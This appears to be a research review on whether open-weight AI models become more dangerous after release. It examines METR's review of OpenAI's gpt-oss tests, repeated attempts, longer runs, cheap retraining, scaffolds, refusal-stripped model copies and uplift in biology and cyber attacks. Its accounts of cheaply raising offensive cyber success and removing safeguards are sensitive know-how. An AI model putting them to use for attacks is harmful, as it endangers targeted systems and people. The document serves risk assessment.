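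METR describes its task as intentionally narrow. OpenAI accepted recommendations only if they concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the elicitation or the tests, and were feasible within 14 working days using data it could obtain. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its public account. METR says it kept its conclusions but, at OpenAI's request, removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft.

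METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, while METR's tally adds up to eight. OpenAI was more willing to improve the training than to add tests. It carried out five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six on further evaluations.

The review led OpenAI to change its tests and training. METR had asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, and it reports that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected the test, reran it on all the models, and added training material closer to the skill it measures. At METR's request, OpenAI also separated failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability, which was necessary to explain why the biology and cybersecurity results differed so much.

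METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth only partly addressed. In the sixth, METR had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, including which expert benchmarks a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process", considering test results, expected threats, available safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds fixed in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had recorded them.

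This is a serious gap in the published evidence, because readers can see that gpt-oss scored below experts on two laboratory tests but can't check whether that was enough to keep it below High, or how much higher it would have had to score to reach it. It is also unclear what the 54% expert score on ProtocolQA represents, since the paper describes it as the score of an 80th-percentile expert and the model card calls it the experts' consensus score. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group made the final judgement, concluding that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field even after the training.

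OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and said it had acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked urgent. It published its reasons for rejecting the other three urgent ones. METR considered all of its own urgent recommendations at least partly addressed, so the three rejected ones probably came from the other reviewers.

One asked OpenAI to use a stronger scaffold in every test. OpenAI replied that it had tried this in part of the study and expected little further gain from repeating everything. That is reasonable given the small gains it had seen in cybersecurity, but better scaffolds might still have helped in biology, and the paper lists simple scaffolds among its weaknesses.

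Another reviewer proposed dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same warning signal. So much depended on ProtocolQA that removing it could have made the decision harder to defend, whatever OpenAI decided. The remaining proposal was a comparison that would count closed models' refusals as failures and fill in answers from models that did not refuse. OpenAI thought this would reveal little, since closed models rarely refused the harmless proxy questions.

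METR also noted that it had not been asked about attackers with more resources than OpenAI assumed. It gave the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the retrained model. OpenAI's budget limit does not cover this case because it applies only to what one attacker can do alone.

### The result describes a model from 2025

OpenAI's reassurance depended on o3 being both stronger than gpt-oss and below High. Even at the time, the margin in biology was small. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025, a few weeks before it released gpt-oss.

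By July 2026, OpenAI's newest models were well past that point. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI relies on safeguards to control the risk from these closed models, an option it would largely lose if it released the weights.

The best open-weight models were only a few months behind the best closed ones in Raschka's December 2026 ranking. Some open models may therefore have reached the level OpenAI calls High, although a ranking of general capability cannot show whether they have done so in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued.

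The cyber result looks especially dated. In 2025, every model scored zero on OpenAI's five simulated networks, four of which were easy. A year later, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got about a third of the way through AISI's simulated network attack. The figures are not directly comparable, because the tests differ and AISI gave credit for partial progress. But it isn't safe to assume that newer models have the weaknesses in long tasks that held gpt-oss back in 2025.

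At least one later release has had a similar test. Thinking Machines published the full weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company held back the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests of both models, tests by four independent organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

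Thinking Machines took a broader view than OpenAI of what could make a release dangerous. It held that not advancing the frontier of dangerous capability was "important but not sufficient" to justify releasing a model. It also asked whether Inkling might make harmful abilities easier to use because it handles more than text, is easy to customise and is widely accessible. OpenAI's study had listed ease of fine-tuning as a factor its scores did not capture.

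Thinking Machines still judged Inkling mainly by marginal risk, so its finding does not show that the model's capabilities are below any fixed threshold.

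## How much do extra attempts, longer runs and cheap retraining add?

Few people who download an open-weight model could repeat OpenAI's training of gpt-oss, but almost anyone can run a model again after it fails or let it work for longer. In published tests, extra attempts and longer runs raised scores substantially on tasks where a model could check its work and try again, but hardly at all on some others. They also help less against a live target than test scores suggest, because many tests let a model start over after every failure.

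### What repeated attempts can add

Researchers measure the value of repetition with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model with a 5% chance per attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Each further attempt adds less than the one before, because it matters only if all the earlier ones failed. The tenth attempt adds about three percentage points and the fiftieth about 0.4.

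That calculation is for a single task. A benchmark contains many tasks, and the model may be unable to solve some of them. Suppose half the tasks are impossible for it and it has a 10% chance per attempt on each of the others. The average score on one attempt is again 5%, but 50 attempts raise it only to about 50%, and further attempts can't raise it above that.

| Attempts per task | Every task has a 5% chance | Half have a 10% chance, half are impossible |
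|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

A single-attempt test would score these two models the same. Success rates usually vary more on real benchmarks, where a model might solve some tasks one time in ten and others one time in a thousand. Each large increase in attempts lets the model solve another group of tasks, so its score can keep rising slowly over a wide range of attempts. The score levels off when only impossible tasks are left, and the number of those tasks determines the final score. OpenAI's 367-attempt estimate for gpt-oss therefore depends on the assumption that the model could occasionally solve enough of the challenges left unsolved.

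Testers don't know *p*, so they run each task several times and count the successes. If 3 of 12 runs succeed, 30 of the 66 possible pairs of runs include at least one success, so the estimated pass@2 is 45%. If all 12 runs fail, the estimate is zero, but a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail all 12 more than half the time.

An attacker benefits fully from pass@k only if they can tell which attempt worked. That is usually obvious when breaking into a program, but not when reading a written answer to a biology question. Someone who can't check the answers might take the most common one, which helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any other. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, 50 attempts will almost certainly include the right answer, but the most common answer will probably be the wrong one.

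### What $36 bought in 2025

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), an early Princeton-led study, showed how much could be done on a small budget. The team used the 32-billion-parameter coding version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5. They limited computing to eight hours on one high-end Nvidia processor, at a total rental cost of less than $36. The model got no help from human experts, stronger models or outside information.

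The main test used 36 capture-the-flag challenges from a competition for high-school students. The model solved an average of 58% of them on a single attempt. The best use of the $36 raised that score by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%, or about eight more challenges solved.

The team compared several ways to spend the money and found that more attempts and longer runs both raised scores on this set and two others, with diminishing returns. Longer runs helped less when the model kept repeating a failed command or when the record of its work grew too long for it to handle. Letting the model revise its instructions after each failure worked better than starting again and took little extra computing. Plain pass@k can therefore understate the results even a low-budget user would get.

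The researchers also retrained the model on a few dozen of its own successes on practice challenges. This raised its score on the test challenges, but training for longer on the same examples made its attempts more alike. The version trained for longer did better on the practice challenges when each version had one attempt, but fell behind when each had many. For example, a model that reliably solves the same fifth of a benchmark's tasks, and no others, will beat a model with a 10% chance on every task if each gets one attempt, but will score far lower if each gets 50.

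Retraining was also a poor use of only eight hours of computing. Both retraining and redesigning the scaffold required a set of practice challenges and repeated testing to check that the new version was better. Most of the benefit came from computing done while the model was in use.

The 40% figure compares one attempt before the spending with the best result afterwards, which could include many attempts, so much of the gain may come from having more chances to succeed and not from a more capable agent. The team also used the test challenges themselves to choose the best result for each kind of spending, which probably inflates the figure a little. High-school challenges are easy by the standards of the field, and the $36 excludes the time and skill of whoever sets up the work. But the study shows that a single-attempt score can badly understate what a user with very little money could achieve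 on tasks like these.

### Specialised retraining can add much more

A larger and more recent experiment found a much bigger effect from training. *CyberFactory* (2026) reports on a specialised, retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters. On CyberGym, a benchmark of software vulnerability tasks, the retrained model solved 58.1% of tasks on the first attempt, compared with 29.6% for the original. Both versions had the same scaffold, tools and one-hour limit per task, so the difference came from the training. The retrained model also beat GLM-5.2 by 14.8 points.

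This result is better evidence of what specialised training can add than of what cheap training can add, because retraining a model of that size takes far more computing than the Princeton team used. It also contrasts with the OpenAI study by Wallace and colleagues, in which training gpt-oss on security challenges barely changed its scores. The training material may explain some of the difference. Wallace and colleagues used 264 competition challenges and acknowledged that they had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, whereas *CyberFactory* drew its training tasks from real-world cases. The models and tests also differed, so the comparison can't show how much the training material mattered. Still, the contrast makes it unsafe to assume that further training will add little to a model just because its developer has already trained it heavily.

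Good guidance can partly replace computing time. In the same project, GLM-5.2 solved 43.3% of tasks with an hour for each. With written guidance on analysing vulnerabilities and no retraining, it solved 46.5% with 15 minutes for each. The 43.3% comes from a single run of the benchmark, so the three-point difference may be chance, but the guided model had only a quarter of the time. Someone with the expertise to write such guidance could share it as easily as a modified model.

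### Live systems remember failures

Wei and colleagues distinguish settings that an attacker can reset from settings that keep a record of what has happened. Someone studying a copy of a program on a private machine can restart it after every failure and try again under the same conditions. On a live system, a failure can make later attempts harder, because a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords and a company's network may block the source of a suspicious request.

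When an attacker can retry freely, pass@k describes their chance of success. Against a single well-defended live target, their chance is closer to the single-attempt score. In the first example above, pass@k is 92% and the single-attempt score is 5%. Preparation matters more against such a target, because the attacker can improve a model on practice material and then make one attempt. A first-attempt gain like the one in *CyberFactory* is therefore more relevant to live systems than an equal gain from repetition.

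A live system's record of failed attacks helps protect that system but not others. An attacker who doesn't care which organisation they hit can make one attempt on each of many. With a 5% chance of success on each of 50 unrelated targets, the chance of at least one success is again 92%. Many operations combine the two settings. An attacker might search for a flaw in public code, where failed attempts use only computing time, and then use it once against a live system.

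The effects of earlier attacks on a target can occasionally help the attacker too. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes a model that saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the same target. An attacker could benefit in the same way from a system that its owners have only partly repaired.

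Most published cyber tests are weak evidence about attacks on live targets, because the systems in them are passive. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. They acknowledge that such tests are far more complex and expensive, and that the results will depend on the defenders' skill.

### Longer runs help on some tasks and not others

A model can also use more compute in one long run, where it explores, notices mistakes and changes course. AISI has studied this more widely than anyone else. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports results for up to 12 closed models on seven benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks cover mathematics, software, medicine and expert knowledge, and were run on six Anthropic and OpenAI models. The results for the other two, which cover cyber, came from earlier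 AISI tests of an overlapping group of models.

The researchers deliberately used a simple method. They raised the token limits, had the models summarise earlier work when the record grew too long, and let them submit more than one answer. The table compares the largest budget in the study with the budget that other evaluators typically allowed, using the upper end where there was a range.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
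|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are averages with a wide spread, and FrontierMath had only 12 problems in this study. The small gains have different explanations. HealthBench scores hardly changed even though the budget grew several hundredfold, so more computing added almost nothing under this set-up. On SWE-Bench Pro, the typical budget was already large, and the researchers less than doubled it.

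TerminalBench's budget rose by only about a third, and all six models were still improving at the limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Software tasks benefit from long runs, but evaluators already allowed enough compute to capture most of the benefit.

McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they tested on AISI's 71 security challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens, but their threshold was low. They counted a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when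 the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled.

Low token limits affect the longest tasks most, so a test with a low limit can miss a model's ability to carry out the long, complicated operations that matter most for risk. AISI found that the computing a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. No model finished AISI's 32-step simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could complete security tasks that take people about 40 minutes, with 80% reliability. With 50 million, it could complete tasks that take people about four hours.

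Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. They solved harder tasks and did so more consistently, though not always with fewer tokens. A test can also become too easy to show the benefit of a larger budget. AISI reports that, with only 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on even the longest tasks in its suite of short challenges.

### One long run or several short ones

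McFadyen and colleagues compared spending a fixed budget on one long run with dividing it among ten runs, each a tenth as long. On Humanity's Last Exam, dividing the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, it added only about three points, and only when the total budget was close to the maximum. With smaller budgets, each short run ended before the model had made much progress.

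The newest models gained less from dividing the budget, and some did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run. A pass@k curve made from short runs could therefore underestimate their ability, even with a large *k*.

The researchers also told the model whether each answer was right in half of the runs on the five main benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback, compared with 8.3 when the model had to judge its own answers. Such feedback is realistic for software, where a model can run its code and see what happens, but not for open-ended questions that no one has answered before.

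Even the figures without feedback are somewhat too high, because the researchers credited each run with its best answer, which the model might not have been able to identify. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

### Do the results apply to open-weight models?

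McFadyen and colleagues tested only closed models, so applying their findings to open weights is an inference, though it has some support. AISI found that, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short security tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Both closed models kept improving up to 50 million tokens, so GLM-5.2 may well do the same.

But models that score equally on a small budget may not benefit equally from a large one. GLM-5.2, for example, stalled around step 11 of the long simulated attack. NIST reports that Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, reached step 17 on average with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten.

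That one success matters more than the average to anyone who can retry. If the true success rate is 10%, ten more attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one more complete run. But one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

The most direct evidence on open weights comes from a defensive task. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) had 19 open-weight and seven closed models read reports about intrusions and write rules to detect them. The benchmark's standard rules allow 70 messages per task and give no credit for a run that reaches the limit, even for steps already completed. DeepSeek V4-Flash reached the limit on 12 of 50 tasks, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 when the limit was raised. Some of that gain comes from no longer losing credit for completed steps, but a user who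 sets no such limit would see the higher performance.

Even when a run hits its message limit, a higher limit may not be necessary. GLM-5.3-flash, which had the highest score in the study, failed to finish two tasks within 250 messages. When the researchers reran them with a limit of 500, it finished in 91 and 60 messages, so a second attempt under the old limit would have been enough.

gpt-oss-120b scored only 0.34, although the higher limit cut off none of its runs. It made an average of 2.5 database queries per task, while GLM-5.3-flash made 11.7. A larger budget can't help much if a model stops early and submits a poor answer.

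### Why OpenAI's curves were flat

This fits OpenAI's finding that extra compute did little for gpt-oss, which tended to stop too soon. gpt-oss is also older than the models that benefit most. AISI and Irregular found that models released since about November 2025 could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed, while older models gained less.

OpenAI's methods also differed from AISI's. In biology, OpenAI tested extra computing by having copies of the model vote, which doesn't help when most of them miss the correct answer. In cybersecurity, it had the model choose among several possible next steps, so any gain depended on how well the model could pick the best one. AISI's models could keep working for millions of tokens and found out when they had solved a challenge.

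OpenAI's main cyber score was also based on 12 attempts at each challenge. A model with a 20% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 12, so the score already included most of the easy gains from repetition. The remaining challenges were ones gpt-oss solved very rarely or never, so more attempts would raise the score slowly.

The flat curves are therefore good evidence about gpt-oss under OpenAI's methods, but they don't show that extra computing is harmless for open-weight models in general. A newer model that can sustain long tasks could gain much more, especially in cybersecurity, where success is easy to recognise. The case for large gains in biology is weaker, because HealthBench scores hardly changed with longer runs and a user asking for laboratory advice often can't tell which of several answers is right without doing the experiment.

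### Reporting scores at several budgets

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report how a model's score changes with the amount of computing it is allowed. Of 61 earlier sources they examined, 69% gave no token limit.

Both ends of such a curve are useful for judging an open release, because the low end shows what someone with little money could do and the high end shows what a well-funded group might achieve. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the evaluator should say so. Wei and colleagues go further and ask evaluators to keep adding attempts and lengthening runs until the score stops improving.

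The curve also needs a description of the test conditions, including how many attempts the model had, whether it learned which ones succeeded, and whether it could reset the target. The scaffold matters too. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on a test of general assistant tasks. The choice of scaffold changed the score of one closed model, Claude Opus 4.7, by up to 28 points when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when they were included. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this.

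For cyber tasks, evaluators could add a measure that Irregular has proposed, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the limit on each run is too low for the model to finish, falls as the limit rises, and then climbs again as money goes into runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a rough estimate of what a sensible attacker would pay for each success, if retries are possible.

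These curves are expensive to produce, mainly because a reliable curve needs several runs on each of many tasks. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a single run cost about $10 on average. AISI is trying to predict results at high budgets from cheaper runs, and to find the smallest budget that still gives an informative score for each kind of task.

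## Can a released model become more dangerous over time?

People can find ways to do more with a released model even though its published weights stay the same. Users build better scaffolds and assemble new training data, computing gets cheaper, and anyone who improves a copy can share it. A release-day test covers only the methods known at the time. The evidence suggests that later methods can greatly improve a model's reasoning and tool use but add much less to its knowledge.

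### A common unit for different improvements

Improvements made after training are hard to compare, because researchers report them on different tests and scales. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, translated them into one unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the improvement, and a model without it would need compute *C′* to reach that score, then

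compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 40% on a test, and users then add a search tool that raises its score to 55%. Without the tool, models in the same family gain 20 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Gaining 15 points through training alone would take 10 to the power of 15/20, or about 5.6 times the compute, so the tool has a compute-equivalent gain of about 5.6. If the original training run used $10 million of compute, the developer would have had to spend about $56 million to match the tool.

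The result depends heavily on how much extra training helps. If a tenfold increase in compute added only 5 points, the same tool would have a compute-equivalent gain of 1,000, although the model would still score 55%. A large gain may therefore mean only that more training does little to improve scores on that test.

### What the 2023 survey found

Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to fourteen examples, including tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. They estimated that the computing for GPT-4's training cost about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000, which many companies could afford. The estimates leave out labour, and some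 of the techniques made a model a hundred times more expensive to run.

New data alone could make a large difference. In one case, researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on carefully cleaned scientific papers, and it outscored a 540-billion-parameter model on a hard maths test. The fine-tuning took an unusually large amount of compute, about 10% of what the original training used.

Many of the gains were narrow. A model that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine gained more than twentyfold on tests of maths and factual knowledge, but almost nothing on translation, even though it also had a translator.

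Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers rather than from their own experiments. Those papers often allowed only a lower bound, and people who invent a technique tend to test it where it works well. One calculation found that a combination of maths techniques matched a 1.2-million-fold increase in training compute, and Davidson and colleagues concede that some such estimates are implausibly high. They also found that prompting a model to reason step by step produced smaller gains in newer models. They have little confidence in any single figure, but think the figures together show that cheap improvements match a ten- to hundredfold increase in training compute.

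Some of those gains are no longer available to someone who downloads a model today, because developers now build several of the techniques, including step-by-step reasoning, into their models before release.

### What later work found

An experiment by METR (2024) supports this. METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, mostly in computing and question answering. OpenAI's training after pretraining had raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, to about 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools and had the model choose among several possible actions at each step. These changes added only 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

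METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work. OpenAI later tried to improve gpt-oss in cybersecurity and got a similar result. But METR still expected substantial room for improvement. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's paid service, and it thought full access to the weights might produce much stronger results.

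Testers also cannot allow for techniques that have not been invented yet. In late 2024, OpenAI introduced the first model trained to reason at length before answering. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this technique improved results on some maths and science tests as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would, probably for less than 20% more computing. In Anthropic's models, about half of the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. The estimates ranged from no gain to a hundredfold, and about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. Epoch AI also had to guess which earlier model each reasoning model was based on.

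Epoch AI studied developers improving their own models. Someone with the weights of an older open model could try the same kind of training on it, but would need a good training system and might gain less. Epoch AI argues in separate work that some advances in training methods help only at larger scales, so a gain measured on one model may not carry over to a model of a different size.

Evidence on scaffolds is mixed. In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models, most of which had run under more than one scaffold. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. One specialised scaffold made models consistently cheaper and more accurate, while another helped some models and harmed others. The specialised scaffolds may also fit their benchmarks so closely that they would do worse on other tasks.

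METR (2026) found a much smaller effect when it tested two companies' own coding scaffolds, Codex with GPT-5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5. Neither greatly changed the length of task the model could complete, compared with METR's standard scaffolds. A new scaffold can evidently help a great deal when it replaces a poor one, but may not when the existing scaffold is already good.

None of these studies followed a single set of weights for several years. Gundlach and colleagues say they have too little data to tell whether scaffolds are improving over time, or how much room for improvement remains. The yearly gain for a released model is therefore unknown.

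### What cheaper computing adds

Cheaper hardware lets the owner of an old model run it more often for the same money. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, halving the price per attempt would let the same budget cover twenty attempts instead of ten and raise the chance of at least one success from 40% to 64%.

Published estimates of falling AI prices overstate this effect. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate that more efficient methods contribute about threefold a year, excluding falling hardware prices. Much of the saving comes from newer models that do the same work with less computing, so someone who keeps using an old model does not get that part.

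### How one group's work reaches everyone

Someone who shares a retrained model may intend no harm. The biology start-up in METR's example could make a model more dangerous by accident, and an attacker with no budget could then download it. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did not cover this case.

Open-weight models can also benefit from progress in closed ones. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that fine-tuning an open model on the outputs of safeguarded closed models can narrow the capability gap between it and an unrestricted frontier model by about 40%.

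Some models have public versions that perform better than the popular ones but are almost unused. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested more than 2,000 versions of four small open-weight models. The popular versions of Llama 3.1 8B answered 83.2% of a set of maths questions correctly, and a rarely downloaded one answered 96.0%. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 40.6% and 80.7%. These results slightly overstate how good the best versions are, because the top scorer among hundreds usually owes some of its score to luck.

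Users miss these versions because they cannot tell which ones are good. More than 90% of the best little-used versions had no documentation of their strengths, and most uploads are poor or broken. This difficulty slows the spread of improvements but does little to stop a determined searcher. Kahana and colleagues developed a search method that typically found one of the top three versions with an average of 50 questions per model, more than 50 times faster than testing every version in full.

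Copies without refusals spread more readily. 10a Labs found that other people had repackaged each original model without refusals an average of 2.4 times, usually in a compressed form that runs on ordinary computers. It counted 8,164 of these repackaged copies, and three publishers accounted for 52% of them. About 89 new originals appeared each month until late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards, as removing refusals became easier to automate.

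Ease of use seems to matter more than the number of models. Each month, developers published about 30 applications built on such models in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The rise began before the surge in new models, as installing them was becoming simpler. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the 1,643 applications it found as explicitly malicious, though it relied on an AI classifier and did not check the results against human judgements.

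An earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found 11,598 models without refusals on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. A few popular models raise that average, since even the tenth most downloaded had more than 2.5 million. Download counts also don't show how many people used a model or what they used it for.

### Why the gains have limits

Improvements often overlap. Two that are each equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute would together be equivalent to a 25-fold increase if their effects multiplied, but the combined gain will be smaller if both mainly correct the same arithmetic errors. Davidson and colleagues expected the combined gain to be well below the product, but had too few studies to measure it. In one of their examples, researchers added six techniques to a coding model one at a time. Together, the techniques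 raised the share of problems the model solved from 6.7% to 12.2%, equivalent to roughly a sixfold increase in training compute, but the last one added nothing. Nobody knows the maximum gain that all possible improvements could add to one model.

An old model may also reach a ceiling, especially in knowledge. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues examined about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of versions exceeded. As new versions appeared, this score stayed about the same on four of six tests but kept rising in maths.

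The difference is clearest in small models. The near-best score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on a maths test, but only from 15% to 52% on a test that relies more on knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also found that models that had only been pretrained were already close to the ceiling on the knowledge test but far below it in maths. Later training therefore seems much better at drawing out reasoning than at adding knowledge.

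These figures include newly built models as well as retrained old ones, so the rise in maths probably overstates how much one set of old weights could improve. The flat results are good evidence of a limit, because even newer models with the same pretraining compute did little better. But the models had no web access in these tests, and a search tool can supply knowledge that the weights lack, as it did in OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss.

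*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) similarly argues that improvements after training are unlikely to let a model match others pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute, partly because some of these improvements work better in larger models.

Users may also switch to a newer model. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so a user who waits can often download something better than an improved old model. How quickly this happens depends on how fast training becomes more efficient, and estimates differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a finding that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls almost threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests the rate may be sixtyfold, based partly on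 subjective weights. If improvements to an old model were worth a tenfold increase in its training compute, new models trained with the original amount of compute would catch up in about two years at the threefold rate, or about seven months at the sixtyfold rate.

Old weights matter less when attackers can switch to newer models, but only while developers keep publishing better ones. If developers stopped, or if new models had safeguards that were much harder to remove, improved copies of old models would become more attractive to attackers.

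### Leaving a margin before release

Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, meaning that protective measures start at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. With open weights, the developer has to choose the size of this buffer before release, without knowing what people will invent later.

Tse and colleagues point out that a model's risk can also change while its abilities stay the same, for example when people connect it to critical systems. They add that open weights can strengthen defences too, so total risk could fall even as a model becomes more capable, if defenders adapt faster than attackers.

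## Do higher test scores mean more real-world harm?

Elicitation can raise a model's test scores long after its release, but a higher score leads to more harm only if someone can use the added ability in a real attack. Controlled trials in biology have found large gains for novices on written tasks and small, uncertain gains in the laboratory. In cybersecurity, where software can carry out more of an attack, British officials reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in late 2026 and partly attributed it to cheap open models.

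### From a score to an attack

When a new tool raises an open-weight model's score on a harmless proxy test, the improvement can lead to real-world harm only if several other conditions hold. The model must also get better at the dangerous task, which it may not if the test and the task need different knowledge. Someone who wants to cause harm must then ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and do the work, which may take materials, equipment and practical skill that no model supplies. They must also escape notice while preparing, and the target's defences must fail.

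If a hypothetical project has five independent steps and all of them must succeed, its chance of success is the five steps' chances multiplied together. Much therefore still depends on the steps a model doesn't help with.

| Chance at each step | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 50% at all five | 3% |
| 80% at two, 50% at three | 8% |
| 50% at four, 1% at one | 0.06% |
| 80% at two, 50% at two, 1% at one | 0.16% |

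A model that raises the success rate on two steps of a project from 50% to 80% multiplies the chance of completing the project by about 2.6, whether or not another step is very hard. But if another step has a 1% success rate, the project still fails more than 99.8% of the time. Raising that step's success rate to 10% would multiply the chance of completion by ten. A high test score is therefore a poor guide to risk if the test covers the easier steps.

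The example understates the chance of success in two ways. First, it assumes that one failure ends the project, but many failures only cause delays. With three tries at every step, each 50% chance becomes 87.5%, and the chance of finishing all five steps rises from 3% to 51%. Second, it assumes that everyone has the same chance of success. If half the people who try have a 90% chance at every step and the other half have 10%, the average at each step is still 50%, but about 30% of them finish, nearly all from the skilled half.

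Real-world harm also depends on how many people try to cause it. A model that makes a field less daunting could lead to more attempts, and so more successes, without improving any one person's chances.

### Large gains on written biology tasks

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, describes mixed evidence of uplift, with larger gains in digital work than in the laboratory. Its main evidence for the digital gains is a trial reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. The other 47, who could program, worked on longer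 problems in only one condition and had up to 13 hours for the most involved.

AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to add.

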